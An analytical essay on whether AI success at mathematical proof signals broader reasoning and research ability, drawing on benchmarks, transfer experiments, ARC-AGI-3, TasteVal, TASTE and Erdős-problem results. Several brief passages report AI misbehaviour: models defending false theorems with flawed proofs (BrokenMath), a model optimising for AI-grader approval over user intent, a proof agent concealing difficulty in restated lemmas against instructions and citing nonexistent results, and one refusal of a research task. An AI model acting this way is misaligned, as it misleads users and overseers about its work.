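Mathematicians can look for a new concept by reading a proof, but to learn whether the system that produced the proof understands mathematics, they have to see what else it can do. Avigad treats mathematical understanding as a set of abilities. A teacher who says that a student understands complex analysis would probably explain the claim by listing problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply correctly. Avigad thinks the same account works for people, algorithms and neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how they come to have the abilities.

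One of his examples starts from 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². This always works, because

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the formula by multiplying out. Avigad prefers a proof that treats a² + b² as the product of the complex numbers a + bi and a − bi, because it shows where the formula comes from.

Someone who understands that proof should be able to adapt it to numbers of the form a² + 2b², whose products also have that form. They should reject the same claim for sums of three squares, since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are both such sums but their product, 15, is not. They should also recognize the idea in other problems, such as counting grid points that lie a given distance apart. Someone who had only memorized the formula might not do any of this.

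A system that understands mathematics should cope with altered problems, notice false statements and use what it knows elsewhere in mathematics, all of which can be tested. We need different evidence to determine whether its skill extends beyond mathematics.

### Altered problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on altered versions of 279 problems from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the wording as possible. The original solution method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one.

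In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, picked at random, give presentations. The question is how likely the three are to be sitting together. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the question is how likely the second presenter is to be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must sit together with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong answers, it treated the hard version as the original problem.

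OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. Every model did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. But the hard versions require more difficult mathematics, so a model could do worse on them without having memorized anything. To separate the two causes, the team read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They blamed memorized methods for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's, or only eight and five answers respectively.

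In the same study, a weaker model, MetaMath-13B, showed heavy memorization: it solved 32% of the original problems from a public training set but only 7% of their simple versions. In comparison, o1-mini solved 94% and 93%. It had learned methods it could reuse, though it sometimes applied them to problems where they didn't work.

In *MATH-Perturb*, o1-mini solved most of the problems on which the familiar method fails. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites many studies as showing that language models have no true mathematical understanding and only match complex patterns, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from the *MATH-Perturb* results.

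These models are now long out of date. Newer ones have proved conjectures that nobody had solved, so they cannot have memorized the solutions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Such results rule out simple recall as a general explanation, but a system capable of hard mathematics can still misread an easy question that looks familiar, as Claude did with the seating problem.

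### False statements and faulty proofs

Many mathematics tests check only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with a bad argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) instead evaluated complete proofs for problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. It tested 11 of the best reasoning models available that spring and found they were seriously limited in their ability to write rigorous proofs. That finding held only until July, when models from OpenAI and Google earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

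Proving a true statement does not require a model to notice when a statement is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) used a language model to turn competition theorems into plausible but false statements, which an expert then checked. The researchers asked other models to prove these statements. Ideally, a model would disprove the statement and work out the original theorem. Models often produced a convincing but flawed proof instead. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this tendency, but none eliminated it.

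The researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of accepting whatever a user says. If they are right, some of the failures do not show a lack of mathematical ability. A model might accept a false theorem when asked to prove it, yet find the error when asked whether it is true. Whatever the cause, the model's answer is still wrong and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

A newer test, BrokenArXiv, takes its false statements from recent research papers and adds new ones each month, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the instructions ask the model only to attempt a proof, which leaves it free to object. A model gets no points for claiming to prove the statement and three for pointing out that it is false. The scoring also accounts for models that change the statement or admit they could not prove it.

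OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is impressive evidence that a model can reject a false statement, but it does not show how reliably a model does so when asked to prove it.

A model that defends whatever a user tells it may defend false claims. Lean would catch these mistakes in formal mathematics, but they could do far more harm in a field without a checker. Skill at proof is therefore a poor guide to how much people can trust the same model elsewhere, even if it reasons equally well there.

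### Training on mathematics alone

Patel's argument depends on the training method behind the proofs working in other fields. Separately, training on mathematics might make a model better at other things, an effect called transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer in more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment.

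They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation. A larger model wrote out solutions, the team kept those with correct answers, and the copy learned to reproduce them. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers. The team then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Average scores, in percent, were:

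| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved its scores in the other two groups, while imitation cut its score on non-reasoning tasks by more than half. Because both methods used only mathematics problems, this is direct evidence that training in mathematics can improve or worsen a model's performance in other fields.

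The gain in other reasoning after reinforcement learning is less general than it appears from the average, because about two-thirds of the gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average rose from about 37% to 46%. Scores rose by 11 points on coding and 15 on science questions, but by less than 3 on medical questions.

The planning score also rose to 68.6% after imitation. The original model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected format, which could explain why both methods raised the score so much. If so, part of the gain came from learning the format. That explanation is less likely for coding, where reinforcement learning raised the score and imitation lowered it.

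Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. They compared each copy's word probabilities with the original's and found smaller changes after reinforcement learning, many of them to logical words such as "but" and "so". Imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

The researchers also measured how far training shifted the network's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. On non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 53% and the copy trained by imitation scored 21%. The size of the shift therefore does not explain why imitation did so much damage on those tasks.

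The experiment used a small model and fairly easy problems, so it cannot show how much a far larger model would gain from proving research-level theorems. It does show that mathematical training can improve some other kinds of reasoning. But the gains depend on the method and vary a lot between tasks, so a model that improves at mathematics may not improve at everything.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

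Models that do well in mathematics usually do well on other tests too. The research group Epoch AI studied this pattern with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted combination of test scores on which models differ most, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in benchmark scores, which reflects doing well on nearly everything. Epoch compared the other components with those from random data and found only one more that might be real, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on it tend to be good at agentic tasks, in which they take a series of actions by themselves, but worse at vision and mathematics than their general level would suggest.

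A model can therefore be somewhat better at mathematics than at acting as an agent, or the reverse, even though both skills usually improve together. The evidence for this is weak, because the component was only borderline significant. The number of components also depends on which models and tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 analysis found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, and another from the same year found only one.

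In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared pairs of tests from the same category and pairs from different categories. The median correlations were 0.68 and 0.79, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. A model's performance in one field evidently helps predict its performance in another.

But the correlation does not show that mathematical training caused the other improvements. Suppose that scores in mathematics and in translation each rise by 20 points a year for completely separate reasons. If models come out steadily over three years, the rising trend spreads each set of scores over 60 points, which gives a variance T of 300. Suppose each score also varies from model to model by about 10 points at random, which adds a variance N of 100. The correlation between mathematics and translation is then

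T / (T + N) = 300 / 400 = 0.75

Yet mathematics has done nothing for translation in this example. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Developers usually train newer models with more computing power and better data, and they train them on many subjects at once. Any of these could raise scores in mathematics and other skills together. The correlations could also arise because mathematics helps the other skills, as it did in Huan's experiment, or because general improvements in language help mathematics.

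If labs keep improving all of their models' abilities together, a new model's mathematics score will be a useful sign of its other abilities, even if skill at proof does not itself carry over. The score becomes a less reliable sign when a lab works unusually hard on mathematics, because it can then rise without the other abilities improving. Labs have good reason to focus on mathematics, since proving famous theorems attracts attention.

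### Time horizons in different fields

Skills can be correlated without having reached the same level. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures level by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from software to other fields. In an early version of the comparison, models had roughly similar horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests, but their horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about a hundred times shorter.

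If both horizons doubled every seven months, as METR had found for software, a hundredfold gap would put computer use almost four years behind. If they doubled every four months, which METR thought possible, the lag would be a little over two years. This gives some support to people who expect other skills to follow mathematics. It also means a model can be excellent at one kind of work and still fail at another that most office workers find easy.

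The estimates are rough, and METR (2026) put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to more than twenty. Differences between fields are much larger than that uncertainty, and METR still describes them as spanning orders of magnitude. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the trends in other fields are similarly exponential. It also says that a model with an eight-hour horizon should be compared to a new hire who knows little about the job, and that such a model can't necessarily do an experienced employee's daily work.

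Models have become better at using computers since the 2025 comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, taking roughly 40 minutes on each. The same model had nearly perfect scores in mathematics, which shows that a model can answer almost all the hard mathematics questions it is tested on and still fail at some routine office tasks. The difference between the scores does not measure the size of the gap in ability, because test designers can make either test as hard as they like.

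### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of whether a model can reason about something unfamiliar. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

In spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they usually failed by building a false theory of the game around a correct observation, such as that pressing a button rotated an object.

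By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, the question of whether loops can cover every link in certain networks exactly twice, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Yet the model scored only 7.8% on games that untrained people could solve. That looked like a clear example of mathematical skill failing to transfer.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for the low score. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized older material when it ran out of space. The low score therefore partly measured what the model could remember. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its setup on the grounds that it treats every company's models alike.

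ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also uses tools from the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one in September. In the adapted setup, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

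Memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort in the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup. Its notes show that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. This is much closer to how a mathematician approaches an unfamiliar problem than the earlier models' false theories were.

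In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again in the adapted setup. Its standard score was 70.3%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports an even wider gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in the adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%.

The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can work out a new game, because people also remember their thinking from one move to the next. The standard score better shows whether the model keeps that ability when its working conditions change. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls robustness the key question about Astra's models of the games. A 30-point drop from changing how the model stores its thoughts suggests that he is right to emphasize robustness.

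Marcus was also pleased that Astra built explicit symbolic models, which he had long argued AI would need. But ARC-AGI-3 does little to test his view that AI does best in fields where answers can be checked, because its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. A good score shows that a model's reasoning extends beyond mathematics, but only to another kind of problem with a clear test of success. ARC Prize says Astra's score is not proof of artificial general intelligence, and that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world.

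High scores can also come from preparation for a particular style of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warned that models can overfit by drawing on background knowledge, even when the exact test questions are secret. Faisal mentions that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles. That network is tiny compared with a modern language model, so part of what the test measures does not require broad knowledge.

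According to Faisal, the organizers think that ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs all draw on the ability to find goals, plan, remember and explore. That is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. GPT-6 improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at both mathematics and the games, but OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so the gains may have separate causes. Researchers would need a controlled experiment like Huan's, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without mathematics and then test them on the games.

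The newest model's results on more varied tests are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, twice the previous best. This counts somewhat against Marcus's doubts about robotics. But Mowshowitz also says that the model has great difficulty working out what a user wants, even though it can solve extremely hard problems. He thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative. When OpenAI released the model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still had work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

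## Can AI choose research questions and judge research?

In a mathematics test or a puzzle game, someone else has chosen what the model should work on, but researchers have to choose for themselves. Roughly, they pick a question, conjecture an answer, choose an approach, carry it out, check the result and judge its value. The steps rarely happen in that order, and a failed approach often leads to a better question.

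A proof of a known conjecture is good evidence about the middle steps of this list, choosing an approach and carrying it out. Riemann supplied both the question and the conjecture in 1859, and mathematicians agreed on its importance long before anyone proved it. Alpöge and Claude chose the approach, Claude did much of the work, and Lean checked the proof. So the proof is not good evidence about whether Claude could have posed the question.

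Proving theorems overlaps with choosing questions. A long proof needs many small conjectures, because the prover has to guess which lemmas are both true and useful. In August, when Claude made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis, it switched to the share of zeros on the critical line. That was a sensible choice, though mathematicians had already been working on the question for decades.

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself, and producing checkable proofs is only one of them. The machine should also propose its own theorems and definitions, pick out a few as discoveries, give reasons for its choice and plan a research program. If it adds its discoveries to what it knows and repeats the process, it should keep finding new ones.

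### Making conjectures by machine

Programs have proposed concepts and conjectures since the 1970s. One early program, AM, used 243 hand-written rules of thumb to explore sets and numbers. Programs can easily generate new statements, but choosing which ones to pursue is much harder because nearly all of them are dull.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to get a machine to learn this choice. Their system, FERMAT, starts from a few definitions and builds others with nine fixed rules. For example, one rule turns the relation xz = y into "x divides y" by requiring only that a suitable z exists. Another rule counts the divisors of y, and fixing that number at 2 gives the primes. Four more rules produce conjectures, such as that two definitions always agree, and an automatic prover tries to settle them.

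FERMAT uses a short program to score how interesting each object is, and the scores guide what it builds next. In earlier systems, people wrote the scoring programs. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write and revise them, and kept the ones that led FERMAT to the most items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, with one minute per run, FERMAT found about 4 of the items on average with random choices, about 9 with the best hand-written program, and 24 with the best programs from the language model.

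A machine can therefore learn something about which ideas are worth pursuing. But FERMAT had difficulty finding the textbook's conjectures, and it overrated equality so much that it produced many redundant statements. GPT-4o-mini, the language model that wrote the scores, is small, so newer models might do much better. A bigger limitation is that the reward came from a list of things people already valued, so the experiment cannot show whether a machine would recognize a valuable idea that nobody had listed.

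### New kinds of object

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that inventing mathematics takes several separate skills. Mathematicians sometimes turn a practice into an object of study, as Alan Turing did when he modeled a clerk following written rules. They also borrow from science. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell certain abstract systems apart. Other ideas come from working on a hard problem, as group theory did, or from connecting distant fields. Gangloff thinks strength in one skill probably does not carry over to the others.

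Gangloff also distinguishes two ways of reaching a conjecture. One is noticing a pattern, which is how the Collatz conjecture arose. It concerns a rule applied repeatedly to any positive whole number: halve it if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and every number anyone has tried also reaches 1.

Gerhard Frey's conjecture, by contrast, came from wanting to prove something else, Fermat's Last Theorem. Frey proposed that if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution, the curve

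y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

would be too strange to be modular, which means that it could not match a certain kind of automorphic form. Kenneth Ribet proved that Frey was right. Anyone who could show that such curves must be modular would then have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which is what Wiles and Taylor did.

AI provers already do a simple version of this when they work backwards from a goal to a lemma that would imply it. Gangloff thinks Frey's step was different because there was no list of candidate curves to search. He argues that today's models recombine known moves, which lets them find new examples of a familiar kind of object but not invent a new kind, however long they run.

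Gangloff admits that this view rests on a pattern in what AI has produced so far, and that it would be wrong if an AI system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful. FERMAT gives some reason to doubt the view, because it reached the primes, one of the most important concepts in mathematics, by combining a few general rules. So recombination can produce an important concept, and the harder part may be recognizing that it is important. Gangloff could fairly reply that people wrote FERMAT's rules, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that how a machine could invent such rules is an open problem.

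### Predicting what mathematicians value

Mathematicians leave a record of which theorems they value, and a machine can learn from it. Gangloff (2026), *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems mathlib's contributors mark as main results, include in lists of important theorems or refer to by name. The study fitted a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features of each theorem, such as the length of its statement, the size of its proof and the range of fields the proof draws on.

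The model compared pairs of theorems from the same field, only one of which contributors had marked as a main result. It ranked the marked theorem higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 83% for listed and named theorems. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. Giving each field its own weights did not help either, so algebraists and probabilists seem to value similar features. The model gave higher rankings to theorems with deep, wide-ranging proofs that were long compared with the statement.

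Judging theorems already in mathlib is much easier than choosing a research question, because somebody had already thought each one was worth formalizing. For main results, most of the useful information was in the proof, which a researcher doesn't have when deciding what to try to prove. A machine that turns out thousands of theorems could still use the method to decide which few to show people.

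### TasteVal: choosing experiments

Patel expects AI research to depend less on asking deep questions than mathematics does, but choosing what to try next still takes judgment. Two 2026 studies tested AI's research judgment, and their results seem to conflict.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave language models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote all the code. This separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at carrying them out. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total.

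Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same programming model under the same limits. They paid the experts to read about the field beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

They measured efficiency by how much computing it took to reach a given score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. They combined the problems with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one problem and 1/4 on another would average out to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. That is like getting the expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely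 changed its result.)

The models were not better than the experts at everything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human researchers first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for a real improvement.

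They also found no new ideas. Another model compared 540 of the submitted solutions with published research, and none contained a component missing from the literature. Most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. But none of the experts' solutions counted as an invention either, so these problems may not have needed one.

The trend is also mixed. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models, meaning how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate has not increased.

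TasteVal tests skill at choosing an approach and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and they say it does not measure skill at picking problems worth solving.

### TASTE: choosing between proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to that skill in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences.

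The study started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer a final set of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

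At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's choices about 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agentic tests.

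These scores are imprecise. If a model guessed on 92 independent pairs, the standard deviation of its score would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. A guessing model could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the test is too small to rank the models reliably. It is stronger evidence that they fall short of 77%.

Part of the shortfall arose because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% covers the same trials, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is well below chance, so it was probably applying a consistent standard that the researchers did not share. When Baig and colleagues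 removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs.

The human standard has weaknesses too. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research. A model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right, but TASTE would still have counted its answer as wrong.

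### Does fast feedback explain the difference?

Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best experts on the four TasteVal problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn report a separate result, with a multiplier of 1.12, but it scored near chance on TASTE. So the use of different models does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

An obvious explanation is feedback. In TasteVal, a model gets a score after each experiment and can change course, so it can find a good solution even if many early guesses are bad. In TASTE, it has to judge a plan that nobody has tried. This would fit Marcus's view that AI does best where machines can check the answers.

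Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by making versions of the four problems in which the model received no scores and did not know the scoring method. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost about half their efficiency or slightly more, but with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with experts was also unfair to the models, because the experts had received scores.

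If the drop is real, feedback matters a lot. But even without scores, Opus 5 did far better than its performance on TASTE might suggest. It usually built its own test, often using public data as a stand-in for the hidden data. Cindy Wu told Patel that the main obstacle would be turning a vague goal into something a model can measure, and building these tests is a small example of that work.

The models could also predict results to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the experiments' descriptions and earlier results in the same run. By late 2026, models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of always predicting no change in the score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. TASTE, however, does not provide earlier scores.

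Fast, measurable feedback probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has shown how much. The models' habit of rewarding proposals for answering the question also explains some of it. The choice of answer key may too, since TasteVal uses actual results while TASTE uses opinions. The researchers' disagreements suggest that feedback would help people as well. The most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, which experiments could often settle.

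In a fairer comparison, researchers and models would choose among the same proposals, and a team would then carry out all of them. This would be expensive, and the value of some safety research might still be unclear for years. AI research therefore lacks a good benchmark for asking the right questions, the same gap Ord described in mathematics.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies that already use AI for research also offer evidence of how much it can contribute. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

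METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

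METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but describes that figure as very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

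The assessment measures how fast the company's models improved, which reflects every part of research combined, so it does not show that AI was good at choosing questions. Suppose programming and other routine work took half of the researchers' time. An AI system that did all of it instantly would double the pace of research, even if people still made every decision about what to study.

The doubling also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far it extends to more complicated work, and a recent test by Epoch AI gives some reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of ability.

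### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This is a more direct measure of who directs the research than METR's figure, but it measures only a share of the work, not its quality or speed. If people led as much research as before and Claude's 26% was all extra, the total would have grown by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. If Claude only took over projects that people would otherwise have led, the total might not have grown at all. To double its output, the company would also need people to get more done on the projects they still led, for example by having Claude write their code.

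The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. TASTE gives some reason to be careful with such ratings, although deciding who led a piece of work is probably easier than judging whether a proposal is good. Leading a project also does not necessarily mean choosing its goal. A person might choose the goal of making training more efficient and leave Claude to plan and run every experiment. TasteVal suggests that current models can do that kind of work well.

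## How much a proof should change a forecast

Studies such as TasteVal test research judgment directly, but famous proofs get far more attention, and some people have changed their forecasts because of them. A proof is evidence that AI has general research ability only if it was more likely with that ability than without it. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many other proofs would have made the news instead.

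### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose someone is 30% confident that AI has general research ability. They name one famous open problem and judge that AI has a 15% chance of solving it this year with that ability and a 5% chance without it. AI then solves it. Bayes' rule gives their new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance with general ability) / (chance without it)

The old odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 3, the ratio of the two chances, gives new odds of about 1.29, which is a probability of about 56%.

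Now suppose they named no problem beforehand, and a proof of any of 20 equally hard problems would have made the news. The chance of at least one proof is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%, with general ability and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, without it. The ratio is only 1.5, so news of a proof raises their estimate from 30% to about 39%, even if the theorem and its proof are the same as when they named the problem beforehand.

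They could learn much more if they knew how AI had done on all 20 problems:

| What they learn | Chance with general ability | Chance without it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solved the one problem they named | 15% | 5% | 56% |
| AI solved at least one of 20 | 96% | 64% | 39% |
| AI solved exactly one of 20 | 14% | 38% | 13% |
| AI solved exactly three of 20 | 24% | 6% | 64% |

If AI had general ability, it should have solved about three of the 20 problems, so solving only one is evidence against that ability. Someone who hears about the success but not the 19 failures becomes more confident that AI has general ability, when the full results would make them less confident.

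The example assumes that the problems are equally hard and that success on one does not make success on another more likely. Real problems are not like that, but a list of successes is still hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the AI tried.

### Counting failures on the Erdős problems

Bloom's website of Erdős's problems is the nearest thing to a fixed list. By August 2026 it had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other fields. They also range from famous questions to ones nobody had thought about for decades.

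Hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots found many of the early AI solutions, and nobody counted their failures. Two of these users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems and presented them as easier than they were. On Christmas Day 2025 they announced what they thought was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. By January 4 they had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution to it.

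Google DeepMind has published how many problems it tried. In January, a team it led reported running Gemini on 700 conjectures that the website listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that of 200 candidate solutions the DeepMind-led team graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct".

Even DeepMind's May count for its Lean-based agent, 9 of 353 Erdős problems, needs careful reading, because the 353 formal statements include parts and variants of the same problem (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). The nine statements the agent settled belong to seven problems, and it clearly resolved only four of those. Two of the seven are still open, because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

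*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) also describes the failures of the DeepMind team's agent. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when told not to. It also relied on nonexistent lemmas that it claimed were in the literature. A list of the agent's successes would not show that it had made little progress on some of these problems.

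A simpler version of the agent also solved all nine problems, though the harder ones cost more. But the team tried it only on problems the full agent had already solved, so nobody knows how it would have done on all 353.

### A list chosen beforehand

Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that most evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost, and outsiders cannot tell how much humans helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these problems.

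Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered the hardest and most interesting still open on his website. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

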